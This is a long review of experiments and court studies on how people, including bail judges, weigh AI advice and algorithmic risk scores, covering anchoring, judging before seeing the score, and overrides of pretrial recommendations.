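A better reply to Collins comes from experiments in which people have no good reason to follow the number. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, told people that the advice they were about to see was useless. In four experiments, people still moved their estimates towards it, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary values. The arbitrary values still influenced people's answers, though less than the advice did. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer.

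Participants might follow an arbitrary number because they suspect that a researcher wouldn't show it without a reason. Hütter and Fiedler found some evidence against this explanation. People's confidence was related to how far they moved toward the number when it was advice, but not when it was arbitrary, which suggests that they didn't regard the arbitrary numbers as informative.

These experiments make it likely that some of the movement towards a risk score is anchoring too. They don't show how much, or that judging first would prevent it. People in Schultze and colleagues' experiments made their own estimates first and still moved towards useless advice.

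Anchoring can improve decisions. Schultze and colleagues found that it affected people equally whether the advice was good or bad, so it could partly offset their tendency to underweight good advice. Shu (2018), in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, tried using anchoring this way in hiring. People who saw a prediction for each applicant judged more accurately and consistently than people who didn't. But those who had worked out a better way of weighing the applicants' qualifications did best when their judgments stayed further from the predictions.

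### Saying "I don't know"

An early answer from an AI can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI model they used almost always got wrong.

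In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The table gives the results of the last two experiments. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
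|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question with the AI's answer on the screen and less than one cent without it. In an earlier experiment without payment for accuracy, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

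Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. Collins's objection applies here too. Whether participants were sensible to trust the AI depends on what they had reason to believe about it, and the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. Someone who expects an AI to be right about three times in four should feel about 76% confident in its answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the case where the AI is usually right.

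The payments provide better evidence that people deferred too readily. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people gave twice as many correct answers if money was at stake, although the advice was the same. People can't learn how reliable the AI is from a 10-cent payment, so some of those who followed it without payment must have been able to do better but may not have thought it worth the effort.

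Nobody in these experiments answered before seeing the AI's advice and then revised their answer, so the experiments don't show whether judging first would make people more willing to say "I don't know". Judging first would at least record that they didn't know before seeing the advice.

### Telling anchoring from sensible updating

To tell whether people move too far toward a number they saw first, researchers need to know how far they should move. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that when people don't know how an AI's recommendations relate to the truth, Bayes' rule gives no single answer, because the answer depends on how reliable they assume the AI to be. A fair test would therefore tell participants how often the AI is right for each kind of case, such as defendants who return to court and defendants who don't.

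Kovach and colleagues asked 377 participants to estimate the chance that people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise. They told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was. Under Bayes' rule, if an AI that is right 80% of the time says someone is over 21, a participant who put the chance at 50% should move to 80%, but one who put it at 5% should move only to about 17%. Participants did roughly the opposite, moving further when the AI contradicted a view they were nearly certain of than when they were unsure, whether or not they knew its accuracy. Average movement would have hidden this departure from Bayes' rule, which isn't simply a matter of giving the AI too much weight.

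Researchers could also vary the AI's accuracy and tell participants what it is. Sensible people would move further towards the answer of a more accurate AI, while the pull that Schultze and colleagues found would not change with accuracy. Another group could see a random number, labelled as random, instead of the score. Any movement towards that number would be anchoring, and the extra movement towards a real score would reflect the information people thought it contained.

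Another way to test for a mistake is to vary the order in which people see the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. So if judges with the same file and the same score reach different final estimates depending on which they saw first, at least one group isn't following Bayes' rule. Rader and colleagues found such a difference when people guessed ages with human advice, and studies including *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) have looked for one in re-arrest predictions. To learn which order is better, researchers also need to compare the final estimates with what the defendants went on to do.

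## Do people predict re-arrest better if they judge before seeing the risk score?

Two online experiments have tested this with profiles of real defendants. In the first, published in 2019, people who judged before seeing the algorithm's estimate made slightly better predictions than people who saw it straight away. In the second, from 2021, the order made almost no difference to accuracy, but the final predictions of people who judged first were closer to the algorithm's, the opposite of the effect anchoring would have.

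### Forty profiles, six conditions

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave pretrial cases to 1,156 online workers and loan applications to 732. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, or that a borrower would default. The researchers built an algorithm for each task. The pretrial algorithm used five facts about each defendant, such as age and number of previous arrests, and was about as accurate as the tools American courts use. Participants judging defendants saw the same five facts plus race and gender. All participants earned a bonus based on their accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, so higher scores are better.

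One group predicted without the algorithm. The advice-first group saw its estimate beside the profile. Three other groups also saw the estimate from the start, but one had an answer form already filled in with it, one got an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it, and one was shown the true outcome after each prediction. The sixth group, called "Update", followed the human-first order, predicting alone and then again with the estimate on the screen.

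The table shows average accuracy scores. The last row shows what someone would have scored by answering 30% every time, given that 32% of people in one sample broke the terms of their release and 26% in the other defaulted.

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Advice-first, with outcomes after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Human-first, first judgment | 0.772 | 0.799 |
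| Human-first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| "30%" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The human-first group predicted better than the other groups on both tasks, but worse than the algorithm. Compared with the plain advice-first order, the filled-in form and the explanations made no significant difference, and learning the outcomes made people's predictions worse.

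To compare the groups, Green and Chen calculated how much of the distance between unaided people and the algorithm each one covered:

gain = (group's score − unaided score) / (algorithm's score − unaided score)

A gain of 0 means the algorithm didn't help, and a gain of 1 means the group did as well as the algorithm. On the pretrial cases, the human-first group's gain was (0.782 − 0.750) / (0.803 − 0.750), or 0.60, compared with 0.46 for the advice-first group. On loans, the gain was 0.82 for the human-first group and 0.68 for the advice-first group.

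The difference between the two groups was small. On pretrial cases, the human-first group's gain was 30% larger, but its score was only 1% higher, a difference of about 3% of a standard deviation. If order had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about 4% of the time for pretrial cases and 2% of the time for loans. Those percentages are probably too low, because they seem to be calculated as if each person's 40 predictions were 40 separate pieces of evidence. The human-first group also did better on the second task, which is somewhat reassuring.

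The last row of the table shows that someone who answered 30% for every pretrial case, without reading any profiles, would have done about as well as the human-first group and better than the advice-first group. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so people can improve a lot just by giving fewer extreme answers. This also helps explain why learning the outcomes made predictions worse. Outcomes are always yes or no, and after seeing the first one, participants started to answer as if their predictions had to be too. They predicted 0% risk about twice as often in the pretrial cases and almost three times as often for loans.

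### Learning from the algorithm's earlier estimates

The human-first group made its first judgments with the same information about each defendant as the unaided group, but scored 0.772 compared with the unaided group's 0.750. About two thirds of its final advantage over unaided people was therefore present before it saw the algorithm's estimate for that defendant. For loans, the share was three quarters.

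Green and Chen suggest that people learned from seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases. First judgments improved over the 40 pretrial cases and improved sharply after the first loan, which supports this explanation. But the advice-first group saw the same estimates and could have learned from them too. Perhaps people learn more when they can compare each estimate with a guess they have just made, or perhaps answering twice made them take more care. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

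It is also unclear what people learned. They might have found out which facts matter, or only what range of answers is sensible. Noti and Chen later repeated the Update condition with 220 people and the same 300 pretrial cases, and their results point towards the range. Unaided participants predicted a risk of 0% in 10.5% of cases. The algorithm never did, and the human-first participants learned almost never to do so in their first judgments. Noti and Chen worry about this imitation, because people's 0% predictions had been more accurate than their predictions in general. (Defendants who look that safe may also be easier to predict.)

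A person's first judgment is therefore less independent than it seems if they have already seen the algorithm's answers to dozens of similar cases. A judge who hasn't seen the current defendant's score may still have learned from earlier scores to judge as the algorithm does. This matters because parallel judging depends on the person and the algorithm making different mistakes.

There is little sign that judging first made people better at spotting the algorithm's errors. In Green and Chen's study, the groups that gave exactly the algorithm's answer more often were also more accurate. People in the human-first group gave the algorithm's estimates no more weight when the estimates were accurate than when they were inaccurate. The better the algorithm had done on the 40 cases a participant saw, the less accurate that participant tended to think it was.

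### Race and the algorithm's influence

Green and Chen also looked at whether the algorithm affected predictions about black and white defendants differently. When its estimate was higher than people would have given unaided, the advice-first group gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. The gap in the human-first group was only 0.07. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured movement in the human-first group from each person's own first judgment, but for the advice-first group they had to use the unaided group's average for the same defendant.

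A second measure avoids this problem by comparing final answers with the algorithm's estimates. Relative to those estimates, the advice-first group's answers were 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, compared with 0.6 points higher in the human-first group. By both measures, judging first seems to have made people's use of the algorithm more even-handed.

Later results are mixed. When Noti and Chen repeated the human-first condition, they again found that the algorithm's influence differed by race, but they didn't find the second disparity. The 2021 experiment didn't find a larger influence for black defendants, or any other racial difference in how people used the estimates. Even-handed use of an algorithm doesn't guarantee fair results. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the algorithm's own errors disadvantaged black defendants relative to white ones more than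 any group of people's errors did. The human-first group's errors showed a larger racial gap than those of people who never saw the algorithm's estimates.

### Closer to the algorithm, but no more accurate

The 2021 experiment in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, was designed to test for anchoring. Its 531 participants read profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each person would be re-arrested within three years of release, giving both a percentage and a yes-or-no answer.

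Everyone first judged 14 profiles without the algorithm and learned the true outcome after each. For the next 25 profiles, they got the algorithm's estimate but no outcomes. About half saw the estimate together with the profile, and the rest answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise. Only the final answers counted towards the bonus. The researchers didn't tell the people who answered first about this rule, so that they would take equal care over both answers.

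Participants' yes-or-no predictions were right 57.6% of the time in the human-first group and 57.4% in the advice-first group. The algorithm was right about 66% of the time. Both groups would have done slightly better by answering "no" every time, since 58% of the offenders were not re-arrested. Participants predicted re-arrest for 59% of the offenders.

The percentages people gave differed between the two orders. The human-first group's first judgments were on average 18.8 points from the algorithm's estimates. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, that is a reasonable guess at how far away the advice-first group would have been without help. The advice-first group's answers were 16.1 points away, and the human-first group's final answers were 13.3 points away. Seeing the estimate therefore closed about 14% of the distance for the advice-first group and 29% for the human-first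 group. If seeing the estimate early kept people close to it, the advice-first group should have ended up closer than the human-first group.

Rader and colleagues found a similar pattern when participants guessed ages from photographs. Those who saw the advice first gave final guesses close to it less often than those who guessed first. Neither result rules out anchoring, because a number can also influence people who have already made a judgment.

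Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have already given their own answer may feel free to accept the algorithm's, while people who see it from the start may want to show that they aren't just copying. Alternatively, people who judge first may notice how often the algorithm agrees with them and come to trust it. The second explanation has less support, because similar shares of the two groups said they trusted the algorithm (79% and 77%).

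Asking participants to answer again may also have affected their answers, because repeating a question after showing someone a new number is a fairly strong hint that the answer should change. Human-first participants said they had revised 59% of their percentages because of the algorithm, and advice-first participants said 36%. Neither experiment had a group who answered twice without seeing the algorithm, so neither could measure how much people change their answers merely because they are asked again.

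### Do the two experiments really disagree?

Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. A forecaster can control only one part of her expected Brier score, the squared distance between her forecast and the true re-arrest rate among similar defendants. In both experiments, the algorithm had nearly all the facts that participants had. If its estimate is a fair approximation of the true rate, the group whose forecasts are closer to the algorithm's will get the better Brier score.

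On that assumption, Green and Chen's pretrial scores give a rough estimate of how far participants' predictions were from the algorithm's. The advice-first group scored 0.029 below the algorithm, and the square root of 0.029 is 0.17, or 17 percentage points. The human-first group scored 0.021 below it, which gives between 14 and 15 points. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the distances were 16 points for the advice-first group and 13 for the human-first group. The two sets of figures are slightly different kinds of average, so they are only roughly comparable, but participants in both experiments seem to have behaved in much the same way.

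Yes-or-no accuracy can miss such a change, because someone who lowers her estimate from 75% to 65% will usually still answer "yes". The final yes-or-no answers in the Pennsylvania experiment differed from the algorithm's in 34.6% of cases in both orders. Participants saw only the algorithm's percentage, not its yes-or-no prediction, and they didn't convert percentages into answers consistently. They answered "yes" for about a quarter of the offenders to whom they gave less than a 50% chance of re-arrest.

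Fogliato and colleagues found that order made no significant difference to another measure, the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen offender with a new arrest got a higher percentage than one without. It measures how well people rank offenders, but it doesn't change if all their percentages are too high or too extreme. If people mainly learn from the algorithm to avoid extreme answers, their Brier scores will improve but the area under the curve won't.

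The studies also used different thresholds for statistical significance. Fogliato and colleagues counted a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand. Green and Chen's effect on accuracy wouldn't have passed that test. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the difference in how far people's predictions were from the algorithm's did pass, although this analysis also treated each person's predictions as independent of each other.

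Other differences in design could have contributed:

- **Practice.** The 14 practice cases may have taught participants some of what Green and Chen's participants learned from the algorithm, leaving less for judging first to add. However, yes-or-no accuracy didn't improve during the practice cases or afterwards, so it isn't clear that they taught much.
- **Rounding.** Green and Chen rounded the algorithm's estimates to the nearest 10% and offered only 11 possible answers, which made it easy to match an estimate exactly. The Pennsylvania participants used a slider with 1% steps. This could change how often people copied the algorithm, but it applied equally to both orders and so can't explain a difference between them by itself.
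- **Effort.** Half of the assessments in the Pennsylvania experiment took 10 seconds or less. Leaving out the quickest answers didn't change the result on anchoring, so carelessness probably doesn't account for it. Judging first did take longer, at about 15 minutes for all the cases compared with 11, and extra attention might explain part of the human-first advantage in Green and Chen's experiment.

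The experiments with risk scores give modest support for judging first. Judging first seems to have helped by moving people's predictions closer to those of a more accurate algorithm, which is not the usual reason for recommending it. This tendency would be a drawback if the algorithm were less accurate than the people using it.

*Thinking Twice* (2026), a newer experiment with 130 participants, also found that people who had to try alone before using generative AI outperformed those who had its help from the start. The first group wrote more prompts, which may be part of the reason, but a judge can't ask a risk score further questions.

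### Yes-or-no predictions rarely change

People seem especially reluctant to change yes-or-no answers. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 Florida defendants would commit another crime within two years. Everyone answered, then saw a program's prediction and answered again. The researchers told them the program was right 68% of the time.

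Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but adopting all the program's answers would have given them 68%. They made few changes partly because they already agreed with the program in 72% of cases. But even when they disagreed, they switched to its answer less than a quarter of the time. In 50 cases they even abandoned a prediction after seeing that it matched the program's.

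In further studies, the researchers tried to get participants to use the advice more. Telling them the true outcome after every case had no detectable effect, but each group had only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. Paying them for correct predictions didn't make them use the advice more either. Paying them to follow the program did, but this isn't evidence that their judgment improved.

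We can't tell whether judging first caused this stubbornness, because there was no advice-first group to compare with. In the Pennsylvania experiment, which tested both orders, yes-or-no answers matched the algorithm equally often in each. The form of the answer may matter more than the order. A person who says "70%" can give the algorithm some weight by moving to 60%, but a person who says "yes" can only keep that answer or reverse it.

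### Showing the estimate only when it is likely to help

A recorded first judgment can also help decide whether to show the person the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen reanalyzed data from Green and Chen's human-first group and found that in 36% of predictions, the person's first judgment was closer to the outcome than the algorithm's estimate. In about a third of those cases, the person made the prediction worse after seeing the estimate.

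They therefore trained a second program to decide when to show the estimate, using 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. It took account of the defendant's profile, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first judgment. They tested it in an experiment with 1,096 people, each of whom judged 50 defendants:

| When people saw the estimate | Accuracy score | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
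| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always, after judging first | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The group in the last row shows what a perfect version of the program could achieve. No real program could match it, because the researchers used the true outcomes to decide when to show the estimate.

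The program showed the estimate in 37% of cases, and people who saw it then usually adopted it. Much of this seems to be because they saw it rarely, since people also relied heavily on the estimate when it appeared at random. Within the random group, those who happened to see it less often followed it more. But seeing it rarely didn't by itself make people more accurate. The random group did worse than people who always saw the estimate, and the improvement came from showing it in the right cases.

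This use of first judgments is promising, but the results are less impressive than they appear. Answering 30% every time would again have scored about 0.781. Noti and Chen also report that people helped by the program scored 0.62 on another measure, one minus the average size of the error, while the algorithm scored about 0.60. But answering 0% for every defendant would have scored about 0.68 on that measure, so people can score higher on it by being too confident.

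The program also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. With a 30% cut-off for calling a defendant high-risk, people who always saw the estimate wrongly flagged 38% of the defendants who kept to the terms of their release, compared with 23% for people helped by the program. But people helped by the program missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% for those who always saw the estimate, so a court might not consider the change an improvement.

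The experiment confirms that people who judge first and then see the estimate do much better than unaided people, with a gain of about 0.6, as in the original experiment. It had no advice-first group, so it could not test whether judging first is better than seeing the estimate straight away.

### From online participants to judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that lay people have an advantage over judges as participants in these experiments. Judges differ in their experience with risk scores, the kinds of cases they see and their courts' attitudes to jail, and any of these differences could distort a comparison. With lay people, researchers can randomly assign whether participants judge before seeing the score, hold the facts constant and check the predictions against what happened. These experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how people combine a number with a short list of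 facts.

These experiments can't show whether judging first helps people use information the algorithm lacks, because participants had almost none. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the algorithm used every fact in the profile and some that participants never saw. Participants would have done best by copying it, so anything that made them defer to it more was likely to improve their predictions. A judge, by contrast, may have just heard that a defendant lost his flat. Judging first may help her use that fact better if it makes her think through what she heard at the hearing before the risk score distracts her, but she may lose some of the benefit of knowing it if judging first moves her further towards the score. To find out which happens, researchers would have to give participants a useful fact that the algorithm lacks, and vary whether they judge before or after seeing the score.

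Judges' decisions also depend on more than predictions. Fogliato and colleagues compared judges' decisions with participants' predictions using sentencing records from Pennsylvania. Judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies but only 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although similar shares were later re-arrested (47% and 45%). The judges were evidently responding to how serious the crime was, as they are supposed to under the state's guidelines. Participants, who were asked only about re-arrest, gave little weight to the seriousness of the crime. Bail decisions depend more directly on risk than sentences do, but a judge must still decide how much risk justifies holding someone who hasn't been convicted.

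The choice of defendants also limits the pretrial results. Green and Chen could use only people whom a court had released, since nobody knows what the others would have done if released. Judges have to decide about both groups, and the defendants whom earlier judges kept in jail may be the very ones for whom a judge's assessment differs from the algorithm's.

Fogliato and colleagues wouldn't be surprised if judges' predictions changed in much the same way as their participants' did, but they are more doubtful that the changes would carry over to judges' decisions. In preliminary data from a real court, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), giving the judge a risk score had little overall effect on the decisions, which gives some reason for that doubt.

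## What do judges do with risk scores in real courts?

American courts use risk scores mostly at sentencing and at the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides on bail. The most detailed evidence on how judges respond to the scores comes from bail hearings.

### How a score reaches the judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the pretrial procedure in a large mid-Atlantic city. A pretrial services agency sent the judge a report on each defendant. It contained two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. It also gave the charges, the criminal history and some facts that were not used in the algorithm, such as whether the defendant was homeless. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, without speaking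 to the defendant or the lawyers. They then announced the decision over a video link to the jail. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there.

Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky judges made pretrial decisions by phone, as Albright (2025) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up points for 12 yes-or-no questions and called a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The officer described the defendant and the alleged crime and could give the risk level as "low", "moderate" or "high". The judge decided within a few minutes.

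In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the score from online records and printed it for the judge, along with a recommendation and the criminal history used in the score. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or past.

All three courts used some form of the advice-first order. A judge could read the rest of the file before looking at the score, but none of the courts seems to have asked her to record her view at that point. The United States has thousands of separate court systems, so a court, probation service, parole board or child-welfare agency elsewhere may well require this.

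No field trial appears to have compared judges who form a view before seeing the risk score with judges who see the score first. Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah varied whether judges saw the score, but not when they saw it. Studies of real courts can therefore show how judges respond to a score that arrives with the file, and whether their overrides are sound, but not how the same judges would have decided if they had formed a view before seeing the score.

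### Why a decision is more than a prediction

A judge who knows the risk must still decide how much risk justifies jail. Suppose she thinks a missed court date does twice as much harm as holding someone until trial. She should then detain anyone whose chance of missing court is above 50%. With that cut-off, the judge who lowered her estimate from 60% to 52% after seeing the score would have held the man at either estimate. A colleague who thinks a missed date is only one and a half times as harmful as detention would have a cut-off of 67%, and would have released him at either estimate.

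So two judges can agree about a defendant's risk but make different decisions. For the same reason, changing the order of judging could affect predictions without affecting many decisions. A shift of about three percentage points, the difference between the two orders in the lay experiments, would change a judge's decision only for defendants near her cut-off.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that judges may have other aims, such as deterrence when they pass sentence. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, which makes their decisions easier to evaluate.

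A judge may also worry about her own reputation. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient. People can see her error if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody finds out if someone she jails would have come back for trial. This gives her a reason to be harsher than her own estimate of the risk justifies.

Researchers also can't see what detained defendants would have done if released, which is why Green and Chen could use only defendants whom a court had released. Detained defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with the same score, because a judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat against a witness. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, without any assumptions about the detained defendants, their data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to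 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### Giving the judge a score at random

The Dane County trial avoided part of this problem by choosing at random in which cases the judge would see a score. It used the Public Safety Assessment, a common tool that rates defendants on their age and criminal history. Further rules turned the ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail.

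A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number was coming next. Staff calculated the risk score for every case but printed it for the judge only if the number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* covers 1,891 cases from the first year.

Printed risk scores changed which defendants got cash bail but had almost no effect on how often the judge imposed it. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printed score and in 705 of the 948 cases with one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76% when the judge had.

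*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), presented in January, reports a similar rise in agreement in preliminary results from the Utah trial, from 42% to 48%. The table shows how often judges set cash bail, calculated from the case counts in both trials.

| Recommendation | Cash bail, score not shown | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
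| Dane County: all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Utah: release without bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah: cash bail | 85% | 85% |
| Utah: all cases | 82% | 76% |

In Dane County, seeing the score made the judge stricter with people recommended for cash bail and apparently a little more lenient with the rest, so the judge's overall strictness hardly changed. Utah judges set cash bail in most cases, whatever the recommendation. Seeing a lenient recommendation led them to release more people, but seeing a harsh one made almost no difference.

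The score probably matters most in close cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a 2018 case in which a man with several misdemeanour charges had missed court once before. The Dane County court commissioner handling his bail thought it was a "close call" and followed the recommendation to release him on a signature bond. The man came to court two months later, but by October he had broken the promise he signed. Checking on only one of those dates would have given a misleading idea of whether the recommendation was right.

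### Did the score make the judge more accurate?

To answer this, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court. The other is setting cash bail for someone who would have returned on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but it can be written as a subtraction:

unnecessary cash bail = everyone who would have returned − those who got a signature bond and did return

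Researchers don't know how many people would have returned. But because chance decided whether a case number was even or odd, these people should make up the same share of both groups, so the unknown part cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

In the first-year figures, 218 people with signature bonds missed court and 487 returned when judges did not have the score, compared with 221 and 484 when they did. The error rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and also found that the score did not significantly change accuracy.

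The researchers then ask what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case. No group in the trial worked that way, but the comparison depends only on cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed, because where they agreed, both were right or both were wrong. In most disagreements, the judge chose a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, so the outcome is known. For the rest, the researchers calculated the range of possible results. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, with or without the score, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have been less accurate, though the analysis dates from 2024 and newer models might do better.

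This doesn't show that the judge was better at telling who was risky. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Since roughly 70% of defendants came to court as required, and 94% committed no new violent crime, a stricter rule will tend to impose more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks defendants well. A more lenient cut-off on the same scores might have done better. The comparison also counts both kinds of error equally, and a county that cared more about preventing crime might prefer the stricter rule.

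These results come from interim data, and the trial covered only one county. After it ended, the county planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). Other evidence also suggests modest effects. An earlier review of 22 studies, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found small falls in incarceration and re-offending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

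### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues studied overrides by 62 judges in 37,855 bail cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges weren't ignoring the algorithm.

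A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been re-arrested if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

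Some of those people were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The researchers used differences between judges to deal with this. The court's rota assigned cases more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. When a judge releases nearly everyone, the people she releases behave much like defendants as a whole. The researchers drew a line through the results for all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below a series of risk score cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's expected results at different release rates.

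An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of judges did worse than someone choosing defendants at random, although the margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points either way.

The averages are consistent with the comparison with random choice, implausible as it sounds. Among people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were re-arrested. If the court had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have missed court or been re-arrested if released. That figure is very uncertain because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot. The main result held up under several other ways of filling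 in the missing outcomes. Under one of them, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so this wasn't just luck. Skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and they had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among the skilled judges.

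The difference seems to lie in how judges used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a program to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. If a judge does better than the program, her additional information is probably helping her. Skilled judges did better than the program, and less skilled judges did worse. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, for example, and too little to warning signs noted by pretrial officers. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

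In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on race and other demographic facts, while skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. These comparisons are only suggestive because the data were too noisy to identify each judge's skill reliably.

The judges' private information in this study was also quite limited. They decided before the hearing, so most of the information they had and the algorithm lacked was already printed in the report. A judge who learns at a hearing that a defendant has just lost his flat has more relevant information, but she also has more chances to be distracted by things that don't matter, such as his manner.

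This may partly explain why the judge in Dane County did better than the recommendations, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. The Dane County judge had the police account of the arrest and sometimes information from the lawyers. The two courts also used different tools, and the Dane County judge may have been unusually skilled. But the largest difference could be in how the studies compared judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a strict cut-off did not count against the algorithm, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood.

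### A recommendation without a new prediction

A recommendation can affect judges even when they learn nothing new about the defendant. Albright studied a Kentucky law from June 2011 that recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring behind the risk levels stayed the same, and most judges already knew the risk level, so the law should have made little difference if they used recommendations only as information about risk.

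The law made a large difference. Before it, about a third of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

Some of that increase might have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, since pretrial officers didn't have to mention it before the law. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the cut-off for high risk. A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate-risk and got the lenient recommendation, while one with 14 counted as high-risk and got none. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, perhaps because of the "moderate" label. After the law the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation seems to have added about 6.2 points.

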